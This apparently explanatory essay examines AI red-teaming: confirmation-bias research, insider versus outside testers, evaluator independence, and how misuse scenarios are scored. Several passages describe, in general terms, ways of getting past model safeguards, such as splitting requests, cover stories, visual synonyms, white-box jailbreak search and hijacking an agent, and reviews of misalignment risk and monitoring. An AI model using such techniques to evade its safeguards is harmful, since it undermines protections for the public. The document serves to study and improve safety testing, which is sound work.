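The students were using a positive test strategy, which means trying cases where you expect a "yes". The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that this works well in many situations. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, explain that it fails in Wason's puzzle because the obvious guess is narrower than the rule. The same strategy can expose a guess that is too broad. If the rule were "even numbers going up in twos" and someone guessed "numbers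 going up in twos", they might try 3 5 7, expect a yes and get a no.

A developer's belief in a product's safety is usually too broad in this way. "The assistant never reveals salaries" covers every possible request, so developers can find flaws even with tests they expect the product to pass, and the puzzle doesn't show otherwise. They are more likely to go wrong by choosing tests that are too similar, because a request that closely resembles ten refused ones will probably be refused too.

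Product testing also differs from the puzzle in how long people have held their ideas. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) distinguishes the positive test strategy, which people use on an idea they are still trying out, from confirmation bias, which leads people to protect an idea they already hold. Wason's students had held their ideas for a few minutes, whereas developers may have worked on a design for a year.

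### Other people's ideas

If people test their own ideas poorly partly because they are attached to them, they should be better at testing someone else's. Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, gave 32 people Wason's puzzle and a wrong answer to test, "even numbers ascending in twos". They told some that the idea came from an imaginary participant called Peter, and the rest that it was their own. After testing it, 62 per cent of those told it was Peter's abandoned it, compared with 25 per cent of those told it was their own. People testing Peter's idea also tried to refute it more often (32 per cent of their tests, against 7 per cent), but this difference was not statistically reliable.

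This study supports outside testing more directly than Wason's experiment does, because its groups differed only in whose idea they thought they were testing. But it was small, and the owners had nothing invested in an idea they had only just been given. An engineer might well be more attached to her own design, but she also has far more to lose if it fails.

People also seem to judge arguments more strictly when they think someone else made them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues in which participants wrote arguments about logic problems and then assessed arguments presented as other people's, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was invalid. But about half of all participants did notice, and the researchers excluded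 them from the analysis. Those participants tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may partly reflect people who weren't paying much attention.

### Positive test bias in software

Like Wason's students, software testers tend to try cases they expect to work. If a form should accept ages from 18 to 65, a tester who enters 30 and 45 learns that it works for ordinary customers, but she would learn more about its weaknesses by entering 17, minus 4 or a word. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software. They tended to check only that the software did what its written specification said it should. Expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this tendency.

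In *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005) review their group's studies and report that testers ran about four tests meant to show that a program works for every one that challenged it. The ratio doesn't prove that they tested badly, since somebody has to check that a program does its job. The specification may explain why so few tests challenged the program. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) asked people to talk aloud as they tested, and concluded that the specification determined which ideas they thought of testing. An outsider who works from the developer's specification could therefore miss the same problems as the developer.

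It is harder to establish whether this bias leads to worse software. In *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, Calikli and Bener (2010) tested 36 employees of a large European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students in computer engineering. The participants did Wason's number puzzle and answered written questions based on his card puzzle. In the card puzzle, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. Many pick D and 3, but only D and 7 could disprove it.

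The researchers then compared the developers' results with the defects in their code over ten releases of one software package in 2009. Most files had several authors, so the researchers analysed 124 groups of developers who had changed the same files. A combination of the bias measures accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation between groups in the share of files with defects. Years of experience made little difference to the measures, but the students, who had taken more courses in theory, reasoned better than the employees.

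That association is strong, but it comes from one project with fewer than 20 developers, so many of the 124 groups must have shared members. The measures also included how long people took and how they scored on logic questions, so they may reflect general reasoning ability as much as confirmation bias.

The company's testers who reported fewer bugs than average did better on the number puzzle, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Testers who reported more bugs also let more defects through to customers (a correlation of 0.82). Calikli and Bener suggest that these testers may have received the worst code, or that many of the bugs they reported were trivial. A long list of findings from an AI red team may likewise reflect the product, or what the team counts as a finding, more than the team's skill.

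*Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality* (Calikli and Bener, 2013), a larger study, used five datasets from two Turkish companies. Measures of the developers' confirmation bias predicted which parts of the software would have defects about as well as measures of the code itself or of how often it had changed. This strengthens the evidence for a link between how developers reason and the quality of their code, but the study didn't test whether someone else would have found the defects.

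### Organised dissent

Organisations can also get some of their own people to disagree, for example by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a plan whatever she thinks of it. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that, among middle managers working on strategic planning in a laboratory, groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990), a meta-analysis, found that devil's advocacy also did better than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice.

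People who really disagree seem to be even more useful. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter prompted others to produce more and better solutions than someone playing devil's advocate did. If listeners know that a colleague is objecting only because it is her job, they may feel they have dealt with the objection once they have heard it.

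Red-teamers are also assigned to disagree, whether they work inside or outside the company. Unlike a devil's advocate, though, they can demonstrate the problem. If a red team gets the assistant to email the salary list to a stranger, it hardly matters whether the testers sincerely believed the product was unsafe. Sincerity matters more when there is nothing to demonstrate, such as when a red team questions whether the company should give the assistant access to salaries at all.

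### What carries over to AI

These experiments used number puzzles, ordinary software and management decisions, not AI red teams, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. The analogy is good for some of the causes, and AI may make them worse. Software testers relied heavily on specifications, but no specification can list everything that people might ask a chatbot. Leventhal and colleagues found that skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one, and still favoured tests that the program would pass. Chatbot developers may similarly imagine a typical user and favour tests that the chatbot would pass with that user. Because a model's answers vary, its failures are also easier to interpret charitably than those of a program that fails every time.

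The analogy is weaker for companies with their own red teams. Cowley and Byrne compared people who owned an idea with people who didn't, and a company's red-teamers may not have built the model they attack. They could have much of an outsider's detachment from the design but still depend on the same launch and hear the same opinions as the developers. For these companies, outside testing would help more with incentives and groupthink than with attachment to an idea.

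Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers at OpenAI found that GPT-4o, when answering in speech, sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Other testers got past the filters of the DALL-E image generator with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. A developer might easily miss either problem, but these examples don't show that OpenAI's own staff would have missed them, or how many problems the staff found that outsiders did not. A researcher could test this by giving an inside team and an outside team the same system, access and time, and counting the flaws that only one team found.

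### The case against outsiders

Outsiders know less about the system than its developers do. They may spend days learning something the developers could have told them, such as that the system can't open spreadsheets. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know how the model was developed, what it will probably be able to do and how it did in earlier evaluations. Outsiders who test an early version may also report problems that the developer has already fixed.

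Another of Cowley and Byrne's experiments suggests how much knowledge can matter. All the participants tested Peter's idea, so nobody had an idea of their own to protect. When they knew the real rule, they tried to refute his wrong one in 90 per cent of their tests, using numbers that broke it. When they didn't know the rule, they did so in 22 per cent. Knowing the answer made refutation easy, and no insider has a list of a product's undiscovered flaws. But an engineer who knows that the assistant checks permissions on documents and not on totals has a good idea of where to look.

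Outsiders also have biases. A red-teamer who expects to find an unsafe product can look for confirmation just as a developer does, and a striking finding brings more attention than a report that the safeguards held. Suppose the assistant responds to a request for the salary list with 40 names and figures, and the outside tester reports a serious leak. Someone with access to the payroll might quickly see that the assistant had made up every figure. Made-up figures would still be a flaw, but one that needs a different repair. Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red-teaming as a contest to collect "gotcha" findings, and want testers and developers to ask together what could lead to failure in real conditions.

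Outsiders do not always think differently from developers. A security researcher may have studied with the people who built the product, read the same papers and learned the same attacks. The two teams would then miss some of the same risks, and the outside team would add less than expected from an independent team.

Insiders can also learn to test better. Branchini and colleagues gave Wason's puzzle to 180 people and allowed each three guesses at the rule. Without training, 37 per cent solved it, and among those taught to list the properties of the numbers, 38 per cent did. Among those taught to list each property with its opposite and base their tests on the opposites, 78 per cent solved it. The last group didn't try more sets of numbers than the untrained group, but they were more likely to try a descending one. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* describes another experiment,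 in which instructions to look for evidence on both sides cut the share of people showing a closely related bias from 50 to 27.5 per cent.

Training like this costs less than an outside red team, and a company could start it immediately. But it probably works best when the important property is easy to name. "Ascending" has an obvious opposite, and a developer could likewise turn "honest employee" into "dishonest employee". It is harder to see which opposite would lead her to the department with one member. Training also doesn't remove the pressure of a launch date. *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior*, a study of software testing teams, found that time pressure encourages people to run tests that confirm what they expect.

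### Mixed teams

The most promising reply to these objections is to combine insiders and outsiders. An insider can explain how the assistant checks permissions, and an outsider can ask why it doesn't check totals. The insider can then check the payroll to see whether the figures are real. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend mixing professions, with technical staff looking for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field for harm in actual use. The study of testing teams also suggests that teams with enough people should divide test design among several testers, because their different perspectives may catch more errors.

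OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that an internal team can make early observations and indicate where to look, and that outsiders can then narrow or widen the list of subjects as they learn more. Internal testers can also cover areas that outsiders can't access because of legal restrictions or trade secrets.

However, if a specification shapes what testers think of, a thorough briefing could pass on the assumptions that the outsiders were hired to question. A company could first have them attack the product with only the information a customer has, and then show them the design documents. They would lose some time to dead ends in the first stage, but they might also ask questions that nobody on the development team had considered. Outsiders who work with the developers for several months may come to share their view of the product, and the company would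 then need new outsiders.

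## What makes a red team independent?

A company that brings in outside testers usually still chooses them, pays them, and decides what they may see and publish. It may also set the scope of the testing and be able to sue the testers or ban them from the product. A red team can be free of the developer in some of these respects and dependent on it in others, so the word "independent" means little on its own.

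A company's control over testing can keep a flaw hidden. Suppose its AI assistant reveals an employee's salary when asked for the average salary in a department of one. The company might choose testers who know networks but have never worked with personal data. It might limit the exercise to requests for documents, or provide test accounts that can't request averages. The testers might find the problem but call it minor because they hope for another contract. They might call it serious, but in a report that nobody outside the company reads. Someone testing without permission might find it and keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

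| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in-house team | Developer | Developer | Potentially everything | Developer | Developer | Developer, as employer |
| Contracted experts | Developer | Developer | Versions the developer chooses | Developer first; testers may widen it | Mostly the developer | Developer can end the contract |
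| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | By agreement, sometimes deep | Government priorities, by agreement | By agreement | Developer can withdraw access |
| Non-profit evaluator | Developer invites it; it picks its staff | Mostly donors | From one document to employee-like | By agreement | Evaluator, often subject to redaction | Developer can withdraw access |
| Tester with no agreement | Nobody | Tester or employer | What a customer gets | Tester | Tester | Developer can close accounts or sue |

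### Who chooses the testers and the questions

Members of a separate in-house team, such as the Microsoft specialists who attacked Bing Chat, can read internal documents and question engineers in person. But their employer decides whether to share their findings outside the company.

OpenAI also keeps most of the control over its external programme. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company picks testers to suit its goals, decides which version of the model they get, writes their instructions and usually sets the format for recording findings. Some testers get open-ended instructions and can explore as they like. A key step after testing, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), is to determine whether the examples break existing policies or call for new ones. An outside chemist may therefore have little say over what counts as a failure, even with no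 financial interest in the launch.

Other contracts let the outside assessor make more of the decisions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who choose their own methods from those who supply extra expertise or resources for the developer's internal assessments. OpenAI uses outside organisations both to run independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and to review its own methods. An assessor who chooses the method can look for flaws that the developer's method would miss.

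Microsoft tried a different approach in 2026 with its External Red Team Alliance. The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no product requirements or fixed deliverables. Pistorius (2026) reports that one of them, Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, received $25,000. If every lab received that amount, the gifts would total $450,000. Gifts of that size probably give Microsoft little influence, but they also don't fund much testing. The alliance also includes a network of specialists who take part directly in red-teaming, which is closer to OpenAI's programme.

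Governments choose and pay their own testers. The UK has AISI, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team of government scientists. A government's priorities limit what its testers look for. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reports that CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure and help with chemical or biological weapons. An assistant that gives dangerous advice to an employee in distress would probably fall outside that list. Some of the work is more joint research than inspection. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company and the government developing test methods, datasets and workflows together.

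A government institute can be independent of the developer but still answer to politicians who want the country's AI industry to succeed. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that some experts have questioned whether the two governments and the companies are deprioritizing safeguards to compete with China. The US and UK institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. They also need a developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model. By contrast, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office covertly test other agencies' controls for Congress.

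### Does it matter who pays?

The best evidence that it does comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required some factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

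Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but remeasurement put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by polluting less.

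The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how likely they were to be caught, all at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also dealt with something close to fraud, in a setting where a second engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. An AI red team's judgment that a model's answer is "not seriously harmful" is harder to prove false, which makes dishonesty harder to catch and also leaves room for unintentional bias.

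In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether experts favour the side that hires them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same criminal case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender with two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The largest difference for any offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time.

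The difference was smaller on the instrument that relied more on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions, and larger on the one that required more judgment about the offender's personality. Nobody had asked the experts to favour anyone. A paying client's influence on a red team is likely to show up first in severity ratings, because judging how serious it would be for the assistant to send the salary list to a stranger takes more judgment than establishing whether it did.

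Neither experiment involved AI, and a red team's client doesn't always want good news. A security chief seeking a bigger budget may welcome an alarming report, and a testing firm may fear that a short list of findings will look like poor value. Still, AI developers could copy the Gujarat reforms by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the testers, and having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. The EU's rules for banks don't go as far, because even a bank that must use external testers hires them itself.

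### How much the testers can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can examine all the numbers that make up the model, observe the calculations it performs on a given input, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access means access to information about the model, including its training data, its documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

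Deeper levels of access let testers do things they can't do by prompting alone. A tester with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input would make a forbidden answer more likely, and search systematically for a jailbreak. She can also briefly train the model to stop refusing, which helps to show whether it lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. With the developer's test records, she can concentrate on what the developer didn't test.

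A fraudster with an ordinary account may not be able to carry out an attack that requires white-box access. Black-box testing of the finished product gives a better idea of what he could do now. White-box testing is more informative about what could happen if someone stole the model or found a better jailbreak, or if the developer removed a safeguard.

Ahmad and colleagues explain that the version of the model testers receive also matters. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it can be awkward to use and doesn't behave like the product. Only the released product, with its monitoring and its enforcement against abusers, fully represents what people use, but by then it is already in use. OpenAI sometimes gives testers API access, which lets them run many prompts automatically, and sometimes the ordinary product, which better imitates normal use.

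Government testers have had some of the deepest access. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors. CAISI's testers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for someone. They combined these with a known way of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought that other security measures made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. At Anthropic, government testers found a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

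Anthropic concluded that deeper access can lead to more sophisticated findings. That is plausible, and somewhat more credible because the company said it after the testers had embarrassed it. But nobody gave a similar team shallower access for comparison, and these testers also had national security expertise that many others lack.

### Why developers set limits

Developers give three main reasons for restricting access and publication: security, commercial secrecy and time. OpenAI points out that publishing a new jailbreak could speed up misuse before anyone has fixed the problem. The same applies to a detailed account of where a company's monitoring is weak. Security is a good reason to choose testers carefully and delay publishing some details, but not to conceal that a flaw exists or how severe it is, because testers can usually describe both without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

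Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things the company can't share publicly. Competitors could use such information, but a developer that decides alone what is commercially sensitive can also leave out what is merely embarrassing. One remedy is to let an outsider read the withheld material and judge whether there was good reason to withhold it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It read the full version of a report on whether a model might undermine its developer, and assessed five redactions that Anthropic had made to protect intellectual property or public safety.

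Casper and colleagues argue that developers can reduce both kinds of risk without limiting testers to black-box access. Testers could run their own analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model, work in a secure room, or sign contracts that make them liable for leaks. However, each of these arrangements ties the testers more closely to the developer. Outside testers who sign a confidentiality agreement are less free to report what they find than an ordinary chatbot user, even though they have more access to the model.

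Time is a practical obstacle because the model keeps changing until shortly before release. Early findings may no longer apply at release, and late ones may leave no time for fixes. Ahmad and colleagues note that a version without safeguards may not exist unless engineers prepare one. But the developer sets the release date, so a shortage of time is partly its own choice.

### Judgments that rest on withheld evidence

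METR and another research group have tested how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, but much of METR's recent work consists of reviewing companies' arguments that their models are safe, which doesn't require attacking anything. Readers of these reviews have the same problem as readers of red-team reports. They have to rely on a judgment when they can't see all the evidence for it.

In August 2026 Anthropic produced a risk report with a confidential version and a shorter public one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers relied solely on the confidential version. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or veto it,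 but made no redactions. The researchers changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions.

They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not credit its safeguards or training for the low risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

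Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have come away with too favourable a view, and needed METR to correct it. But that reader still can't examine the examples and judge whether METR interpreted them well. The veto is also a problem, even though Anthropic didn't use it, because when a company can block a review, the public can't tell whether it has blocked others. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic was not using its veto to suppress criticism.

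Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October 2026, five days before this review came out. Six METR employees now work in its offices, with company equipment and access similar to its staff's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

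Redaction can be less damaging when evaluators are free to disclose it. For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had been redacted and say whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold in July. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve that report, though any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

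Outside reviewers can also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed a February report by Anthropic and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND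 Corporation, a research organisation, to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that the charity intended the money for METR.

Anthropic's criteria for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Refusing cash helps METR meet the financial criterion, because the company it is judging doesn't pay its salaries. Its operational independence is more doubtful, since it can't do this work without access that Anthropic could take away. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't just say what Anthropic wants. But they don't show whether friendship or the fear of losing access softened some of its wording, and the forensic experts' scores are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

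Even a perfectly independent evaluator's judgment can be opaque, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. The science of whether an AI system might escape human control is young and has no settled methods for an auditor to apply. When experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, it matters more that many of them can see it. The UK AI Security Institute also considers the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

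### Testers with no agreement

People who attack a chatbot from ordinary accounts are self-selected, and the company can't edit what they write. But they get only black-box access, and the company can close their accounts. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films, as he and Gary Marcus recount in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). He could still publish, but he had to open new accounts to continue the investigation.

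Lawsuits are the more serious threat. American law on computer misuse predates chatbots, and a researcher can't be sure how a court would treat someone who deliberately broke a provider's terms. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether "security" includes testing a chatbot for racism or for encouraging self-harm.

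*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for testing. The technical protection is necessary because a tester's prompts look like an abuser's, so an automatic filter can ban her even if no one intends to silence her.

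*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, combines these protections with arrangements for handling reports. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, and a shared system would pass each report to every company whose product might be affected. In software security, companies have long invited such reports and often pay for them.

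A safe harbour would also protect some people who only pretend to be researchers. A fraudster whose account the company has flagged could say he was testing the system. Companies can reduce this risk by attaching conditions, such as prompt reporting and a ban on accessing other people's data, or by letting a university vouch for its researchers. But if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith, it may give the least protection to the critics it most dislikes.

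### What the rules require

The EU has gone furthest in writing independence into its rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but lets them do it themselves. Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. They do not need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none.

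Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who follow set conditions, and they normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. The developer still decides which applicants to admit, but must publish its criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way.

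Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit isn't a red-team exercise, so the law doesn't guarantee that anyone will attack a model.

The federal government depends on developers to give it early access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with CAISI when the Trump administration announced in 2026 that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft would join, Rozen and Godoy report. Anthropic supplied released and unreleased models and documentation of known weaknesses, Google DeepMind promised its proprietary models and data, and Microsoft did not say which models it would include. Companies have also signed the White House Accord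 on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic says they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings could withhold its next model until release, leaving the government's testers with the same access as any other customer.

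## How are misuse scenarios tested?

When testing a model for misuse, testers treat the user as the adversary and examine three separate questions: whether the model will answer the user, whether the answer is correct, and whether it gives the user uplift, meaning the ability to do more with the AI than with other available means.

A chatbot asked how to make a poison may refuse, even though it could have answered correctly. It may give a recipe that doesn't work, or one that works but that the user could have found in ten minutes at a library. The chatbot has made the user more dangerous only if it answers, the answer is correct, and the user couldn't easily have found it elsewhere. People often take a shocking answer as proof of all three because it is easy to quote, whereas checking its accuracy and novelty takes much longer.

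### Choosing an attacker and a harm

Testers start with a threat model. For the company's AI assistant, the threat model might describe an employee with an ordinary account and no programming skill who wants to cheat a thousand pensioners out of their savings.

Test results can depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, runs public competitions to break models' safeguards and uses the attacks in its own tests. Its public record of the results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, lists 4,508 red-teamers alongside the November 2026 competition. They sent 5.7 million messages, and about one in 36 worked, but only 1,179 red-teamers, about a quarter, ever succeeded. A test that imitated a typical participant would make a model look much safer than a test that imitated the best one.

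Next, the testers divide the crime into steps and write a task for each. The employee has to find the pensioners' addresses, write a letter that seems to come from their pension fund, reply to people who have doubts, and collect the money without the bank noticing. The assistant's help matters most on any step that would otherwise have stopped him. If he already writes good letters but has no way to collect the money, an assistant that improves his letters adds little.

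The tasks should also reflect how criminals ask for help. Criminals split a job into parts that each look harmless, and they invent cover stories. Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, businesses and public bodies, accounts for both when it tests whether models would help with hacking. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the company's graders score a conversation as a whole, so if three partial answers add up to a working attack tool, they treat the model as having supplied it. The graders also ignore claims such as "I am a penetration tester" and score what the user asked for.

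### Deciding what counts as a failure

Competent reviewers can disagree about what is harmful, so testers need a written definition of a violation before they see any answers. Without one, a team hoping for a striking result can also lower its standard after seeing them. For the pension fraud, the rule might be that the assistant fails if it writes a letter in the pension fund's name asking for money or account details. A general explanation of how such frauds work would not count as a violation, since pensioners and their families need it too.

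Scale's graders score the request and the response separately. They score the request from the prompt alone, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score the response by what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets working attack code still has to find a victim, while one who gets only an explanation also has to write the code. The two scores together decide how serious the finding is. If a model writes a working program that scans for weaknesses, Oathout and colleagues rate the finding as medium when the user wanted to check his own code and critical when he had named a target.

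In September 2026 Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts about hacking. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and recorded a violation when an answer was both meant for attack and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did worst, with violations on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16 per cent, and the two best stayed below 1 per cent.

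These figures mostly measure whether a model will help. An answer can be specific enough to act on and still be wrong, and an automated judge may miss the error. Each prompt was a single message, so the test didn't cover attackers who split a task across several messages. Scale recommends testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having cybersecurity experts decide whether what it built is dangerous. The company calls its score for responses "capability uplift", but graders estimate it by reading the answer, whereas a controlled trial measures uplift by comparing what people achieve with and without the model.

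### With and without safeguards

Where they can, testers run the same tasks on a version of the system without safeguards to see how much the product's safety depends on those safeguards. If that version gives a fraudster nothing useful, the safeguards hardly matter yet for preventing fraud.

Developers can switch off some safeguards more easily than others. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists the main safeguards that some developers use: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, and restricting who may use the model. A developer can turn off monitoring for a test in an afternoon, but can't easily add the knowledge that filtering kept out of the model. Testers who want to measure the effect of filtering therefore need a second model trained on the unfiltered data.

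Outsiders can rarely ask for a model without safeguards, but they can compare two products that contain the same model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI both as consumer apps and through the API, the connection that software developers use. Companies tend to add fewer protections to the API, so differences in the results give some idea of what the app's extra protections do.

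When the safeguards themselves are under test, testers attack them with jailbreaks. Gray Swan's tracker gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. These are its figures for three models that it tested in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
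| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker can try repeatedly, so the chance of eventual success is higher than these rates, but getting past a safeguard doesn't always yield useful information. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Both Gray Swan and Scale have a commercial interest in alarming results, which help sell testing. This doesn't invalidate their figures, but independent replication would make them more convincing.

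### Is the answer correct?

Answering this question requires experts in the subject. For the pension fraud, a bank fraud investigator would know whether the employee's plan for collecting the money would get past a bank's checks. Weapons experts can often find a mistake that would make the instructions fail just by reading them, so nobody has to carry them out.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO talked to experts and then chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO used statistics to pick the four most popular platforms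 and randomly assigned each to a scenario.

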